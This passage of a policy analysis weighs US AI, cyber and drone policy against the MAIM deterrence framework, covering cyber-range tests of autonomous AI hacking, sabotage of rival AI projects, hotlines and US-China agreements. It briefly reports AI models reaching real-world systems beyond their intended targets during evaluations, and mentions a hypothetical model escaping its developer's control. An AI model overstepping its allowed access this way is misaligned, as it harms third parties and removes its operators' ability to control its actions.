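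The clearest support for cyber offense is in the budget law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, nineteen days before the Plan came out. The law provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations as part of a package for Indo-Pacific Command. That command's main concern is China, but the law does not define the operations or name their targets.

The same law gives $250 million to expand Cyber Command's work on AI, far more than the roughly $5 million that the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2026 to start a new AI project at the command. Cyber Command both defends and attacks networks, so the public cannot tell how much of the money is for offense.

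In March 2026 the White House published a national cyber strategy. It promises to use both offensive and defensive operations to shape adversaries' behavior, and it supports using AI agents to defend networks and disrupt attackers. The strategy endorses offense much more openly than the Plan does, but it is aimed at hostile governments and criminals in general, not at a state close to building superintelligence.

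The military has also had access to a suitable model, since Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov allowed offensive cyber operations. The terms are not evidence that the agencies used Claude for such operations.

### What public documents can show about secret programs

Public documents can show how much money Congress provides, which office receives it and what officials are willing to announce, but they rarely show which networks a military has entered or what it could do there. More than 15 years after Stuxnet was discovered, the US government has never officially acknowledged a role in it. When officials do mention an operation, they give few details. In January 2026, Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command had supported the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but he did not explain how.

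A secret program to sabotage foreign AI projects would leave almost the same public record as no program, so the absence of a public plan is very weak evidence that no plan exists. The Plan's recommendation to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects would serve MAIM's first need, but it is not evidence of plans for sabotage.

The US government's public silence on sabotaging rival AI projects is better evidence about deterrence than about whether the United States has the capability. Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, because a state will not be deterred by a response it does not expect. A secret capability could stop a project but would do little to discourage a state from starting one. US officials could have warned China privately, or China may assume that the United States would act, but neither would be as clear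 as the declared policy described in the strategy.

### AI hacking ability in December 2026

When the strategy came out in March 2025, AI systems that could hack faster and more cheaply than people were mostly a prediction. The best recent evidence on such systems comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI models in "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks built for practice attacks.

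In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

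AISI published the Zero Energy results on December 1, 2026. The table's figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| OpenAI model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

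The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI had spent five months on the range with help from a security firm, and its chief executive said he had expected it to hold for much longer. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design, called the change a "major step change" in the title of its response.

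The test conditions favored the models in three ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such tasks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as explained in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Switching off the safeguards matters little for military use, because a military would probably want a version without them. The lack of a security team matters much more, since a real AI company or defense ministry has people who look for intruders and shut them out.

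All the runs were also against the same network, Zero Energy. By the arithmetic used for drone tests, 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate on that network as low as about 78%, which is still very high. But they are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed against other networks.

Results were more mixed in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested whether the model could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels may not closely match how difficult the challenges are for models.

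These results help in judging the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra and that AISI supports. OpenAI says a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is better evidence for the second ability than for the first.

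For ordinary cyber offense, the strategy's prediction now looks right. At $168 per run, the $1 billion in the budget law would pay for nearly 6 million runs, so the cost of computing does not limit a military's attacks. Good intelligence, access to isolated networks and the time of the people who choose targets are scarcer. However, Martin reported in September that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the rise in patches, although a senior British official warned that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can.

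The implications for MAIM are less clear. A state that wants to sabotage the leading AI project will usually be behind in AI, so the project may have better AI hackers, which its owners can use to find and fix weaknesses first. But an attacker needs only one way in, and it can also recruit an insider or attack the power supply. AI progress probably makes it easier for the leader to sabotage rivals than for rivals to sabotage the leader, and MAIM depends most on the latter.

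AI hacking agents may also break into systems they were not meant to attack. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords, according to Martin. If something similar happened during an attack on a data center, the attack could spread to a hospital that rents servers in the same building. The strategy would have a person approve any attack this severe. But approval at the start does not control what an AI agent does over the next 15 hours, so the operators would also need firm limits on which systems it can reach and a way to stop it.

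### The verdict on cyber offense and sabotage

The Plan omits AI for cyber offense, but US policy as a whole partly matches the Superintelligence Strategy. Congress has funded offensive operations and Cyber Command's AI work, and the 2026 cyber strategy supports the use of AI agents. The match is partial because the public documents do not show how much of the AI money is for attack, and they contain no rule like the Superintelligence Strategy's on human approval of severe cyberattacks. Cyber Command's interest in AI predates the Superintelligence Strategy, since it set up an AI task force in 2024.

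Public policy omits sabotage of rival AI projects. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had requested both intelligence collection and offensive cyber capabilities, and the Plan includes the first but not the second. This is weak evidence that the fund did not shape the Plan, because a government that accepted the request for cyber capabilities might well have kept that secret.

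## Hotlines, escalation rules and the aim of dominance

A country that builds large numbers of autonomous drones and prepares to sabotage its rivals' AI projects needs ways to stop an accident from becoming a war. The Superintelligence Strategy recommends several, but the US government included none of them in the AI Action Plan or the drone order. In the fall of 2026 the United States and China agreed on some similar measures, but by early December they had published few details.

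### What the strategy asks of rivals

Superintelligence Strategy has only one sentence on hotlines and routine exchanges for drones, and does not specify who should answer the hotlines or what the exchanges should cover.

"Superintelligence Strategy" gives more detailed advice on AI projects. It recommends that rivals spell out an escalation ladder for one another, rising from espionage through sabotage and a physical strike on a data center to broader hostilities. In its example, stealing model weights counts as covert sabotage and deleting code as overt sabotage. Broader hostilities include attacking many data centers at once or threatening targets unrelated to AI.

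If both sides know the escalation ladder, a government that discovers that one of its training runs has been corrupted is more likely to see this as a response to its AI project than as the start of a wider war.

The strategy models data center inspections on the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check for hidden deployments. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system might one day inspect a data center's code on-site and report only whether the center was building a destabilizing model. They call this speculative. Both sides would have to trust the AI inspector, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. The precedent isn't very encouraging either, since the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

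### A drone crosses a disputed line

Suppose countries A and B both claim a strip of sea. At 2:00 a.m. one of A's unarmed patrol drones loses its satellite signal and drifts across the line that B defends. A also has armed drones nearby, and their software may return fire if B attacks the patrol drone.

| Time | Without a hotline | With a hotline |
|---|---|---|
| 2:03 | B's radar operators see the drone and cannot tell whether it is armed. | B's operators see the same thing, and their duty officer phones A's. |
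| 2:06 | B shoots the drone down. | A's officer explains that the drone is unarmed and lost, and promises to turn it around. |
| 2:08 | A's armed drones classify the loss as an attack and strike B's missile battery, killing four soldiers. | A's operator steers the drone back by compass while B tracks it. |
| 2:40 | Aides wake B's leaders with the news that A has crossed the line and killed soldiers. | B's officer writes a report for the morning. |

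This example favors the hotline, because A's officer answers quickly, knows what happened and tells the truth. In a real crisis, B would have to decide whether to believe A's officer. Suppose B's officers initially think there is a 20% chance that the crossing is an attack. They expect A to offer an innocent explanation in 90% of accidents, but also in 50% of attacks, to gain time. Hearing such an explanation would lower their estimate only to 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 12%.

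If A then turns the drone around, B learns far more. If A would do this in 70% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, seeing the drone turn around lowers B's estimate of the chance of an attack to about 1%. A hotline is therefore most useful for arranging actions that the other side can check.

An unanswered hotline is dangerous because it can alarm B more than having no hotline would. With the same figures, A would be silent in 10% of accidents and 50% of attacks, so silence would raise B's estimate of the probability of an attack to 56%. Without a hotline, that estimate would have stayed at 20%.

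The United States has had trouble reaching Chinese officials during crises. After a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. The hotline between Washington and Moscow has a better record. During the 1967 Middle East war, President Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship, not to join the fighting.

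Routine exchanges could provide some of this information in advance. If A had told B how its drones behave after losing a signal, B's operators might have recognized the pattern without a call. In 1972, the US and Soviet navies agreed on rules and signals for encounters at sea, and they met regularly to review incidents.

These measures do not help if the weapons fire before people can talk. A's armed drones fired two minutes after the patrol drone was lost, too soon for most phone calls to take place. A hotline for autonomous weapons therefore also needs an automatic pause like the one that stopped the 2010 flash crash.

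### What the Plan and the drone order contain

The Plan's chapter on international diplomacy and security, where a proposal for hotlines would fit, has seven parts. They call for promoting AI exports to allies, countering Chinese influence in international bodies, enforcing controls on AI chips, closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, persuading allies to adopt similar protections, testing frontier models for security risks and investing in biosecurity. The chapter treats China as a competitor to restrain, and none of its headings concerns talks with China.

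Trump's drone order has no comparable measure either. Its exchanges with foreign countries are sales.

One defense of the omission is that the Plan mostly assigns work to domestic agencies, while presidents and diplomats set up hotlines. Some channels with China also already existed. The two militaries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, and in 2014 they agreed to notify each other of major activities and follow rules for safe encounters at sea and in the air. But these arrangements are fragile. China suspended several military talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed them only after a summit in November 2023. The arrangements also date from a time when nearly all the ships and aircraft involved had crews who could answer a radio.

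### US-China agreements in the fall of 2026

President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, days after American and Chinese officials had discussed AI during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed that their militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

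The AI incident channel and the military memorandum address different dangers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. It might be used, for example, if an AI model escaped its developer's control and began attacking foreign networks. The military memorandum is closer to what the strategy proposes for drones. However, a drone that crosses a border because its AI failed could fall under both, and officers should not have to work out which line to use during the incident.

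EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. If neither side knows how serious an incident must be before the other reports it, silence could mean that nothing happened, that the other side considers the incident unimportant, or that it is hiding something.

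Work on the military side continued on November 2 and 3, when officials met in Washington for an annual working group on crisis communications. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The memorandum was moving slowly. The South China Morning Post attributed this to disagreements within the US administration, according to Церковный's Russian news report *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026). It is unclear whether the two sides had signed it by early December.

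Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, China, on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement extends a narrower understanding from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

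One of Bessent's descriptions covers all military decisions, and the other covers only major actions. The first would go further than the strategy's advice on human approval and would seem to rule out automated defenses that the US Navy has used for decades. The second is very close to the strategy's advice and much more plausible, but each government would decide for itself what counts as major. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on November 28 that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

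### The Political Declaration and the 2026 summit

The United States has been less willing to accept rules that many countries write together. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023, under Biden. States that endorse this nonbinding document promise, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test their systems and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. China and Russia had not, so it did little to address the rivalries that are the strategy's main concern.

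In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed principles for using AI in war. Neither the United States nor China did, although the United States had endorsed the documents from the two earlier summits in the series. Trump took a similar position in Shenzhen, opposing global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

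This preference for direct deals with China does not seriously set back the strategy's aims. A hotline needs only two parties, and a Chinese officer could not have used a declaration signed by 35 countries to work out whether an American drone was lost or attacking.

### What "global dominance" means

The Plan's stated aim could make such deals harder. The White House describes AI as a race for "global dominance", and the Plan opens with a statement by Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Superintelligence Strategy warns that rivals will respond to an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with sabotage.

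Taken literally, the Plan's goal is one that Superintelligence Strategy warns against. The White House writes that America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world, but Superintelligence Strategy predicts that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities. A large enough American lead could therefore provoke sabotage, even if companies had gained that lead mainly to sell software.

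But much of the Plan suggests that the White House meant a lead in markets and military technology, not sole control of superintelligence. It says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It calls for exporting American AI and encourages companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, including people in China. A government seeking a monopoly on the most powerful AI would be unlikely to encourage such releases. The Plan also compares AI to the space race, which the United States won without gaining control over the Soviet Union.

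The strategy's example of a bid for monopoly is a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, proposed by a US congressional commission, in which the government would gather chips and top researchers in a desert compound. The Plan instead relies on private companies. The strategy also aims to keep "the broader Western world" at the forefront of AI, so it does not treat every lead as a provocation.

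The milder interpretation fits the Plan better, but deterrence depends on what Chinese officials believe the words mean. They have reason to plan for the worse one, since a company that begins with a market lead could later build superintelligence. The administration has since made its meaning less clear by renaming AI "super intelligence". The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in September, while China's State Council called the same talks an "AI Dialogue", as quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). An American official who now promises dominance in "super intelligence" could mean better chatbots or the kind of project that *Superintelligence Strategy* expects rivals to attack.

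Bessent argued in November that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement on military use. That may be true of a rule about launching attacks, because both countries can compete while keeping people in charge of their weapons. His claim is harder to believe of MAIM, because the size of one side's lead might cause the other to act.

### Objections to MAIM and the replies

Critics doubt that states could agree on when a rival's lead has become intolerable. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued in March 2025 that MAIM lacks the clear red lines of nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is a single event, while AI improves gradually. The strategy's escalation ladder ranks acts of sabotage by severity, but it does not solve this problem because it does not specify which AI project would justify each act.

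The strategy comes closest to drawing a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research without human involvement and design their successors. This is a sensible place for one, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rapid recursion to bring either loss of control or a decisive advantage. But companies automate research one task at a time, so a rival would struggle to tell when humans had stopped playing an important part, and by then it might have little time to respond.

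The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than Superintelligence Strategy assumes. A state could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Counting a rival's chips gives only a rough estimate of its progress, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025, when it surprised many observers with a strong model trained on relatively modest computing power.

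Superintelligence Strategy argues that spying on most AI companies is easy and would take only a previously unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the workplace messaging app. Such spying could well reveal what researchers were planning, which satellite images cannot. However, it depends on companies staying badly protected, and the Plan aims to improve their security. Inspections could replace some of the information lost as security improves, so it matters more that the US has not proposed any.

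Another objection, raised by three RAND researchers in 2025, is that sabotage could start the war it is supposed to prevent. This is the most serious objection if the target belongs to a nuclear power. *Superintelligence Strategy* answers that states should rely on cyberattacks, some of which leave few traces and so cause little diplomatic damage. It adds that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which helps attackers hide sabotage.

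Because sabotage can look like an ordinary failure, a government that lost a training run to faulty chips might blame a rival and retaliate. MAIM requires states to be open about their readiness to sabotage. They can still hide individual attacks, but this openness makes false suspicion more likely. A working channel for AI incidents would be useful, although the accused state would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty.

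Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The Superintelligence Strategy supports the title's claim by criticizing three alternatives. It argues that dangerous AI would spread to terrorists if there were no restrictions, that states would cheat on a voluntary moratorium because they could not verify it, and that a government project to gain a monopoly would provoke rivals. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out a combination of verified limits and ordinary diplomacy, which might need less sabotage. It also does not show that MAIM would work, since the best of several weak options can still fail.

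### Military build-up without the safeguards

More weapons do not necessarily weaken MAIM. A state with better cyber forces can more credibly threaten to disable a rival's project, and Superintelligence Strategy itself expects large-scale drone production. But each additional autonomous drone near a disputed line increases the risk of an accident.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals have 10 incidents a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to serious fighting. The annual risk is about 1%. If more drones raise the number of incidents to 200, the risk becomes 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. A hotline that halved the danger of each incident would reduce this to about 10%, still far above the original 1%. Safeguards would have to make each incident about twenty times less dangerous to cancel out the twentyfold rise. Keeping drones farther from disputed lines, which would reduce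 the number of incidents, might therefore help more than improving the hotline.

These accidents matter for MAIM because it depends on governments recognizing a limited attack as limited. If a data center failed in the same week that drones exchanged fire, leaders could easily assume the two were connected. Building up autonomous forces without the safeguards therefore probably weakens MAIM, mostly by making a crisis harder to interpret. The size of this effect depends on where the drones operate and whether they can fire without permission, and there is little public evidence on either.

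### The verdict on safeguards and dominance

The Plan and the drone order leave out the confidence-building measures. The two militaries were already talking, which makes the omission weaker evidence of indifference than it would otherwise be. But the government was ordering a much larger drone force and proposed nothing new alongside it.

US policy as a whole partly matched the strategy on hotlines and exchanges by December 2026. The working group meets, and both governments have promised an incident channel and a military memorandum. The best evidence of a real change would be a signed text with named offices and regular test calls. Public US policy still lacks an escalation ladder for AI projects and transparency into data centers. MAIM depends most on these two measures, and they are the hardest for a government seeking "unchallenged" dominance to offer.
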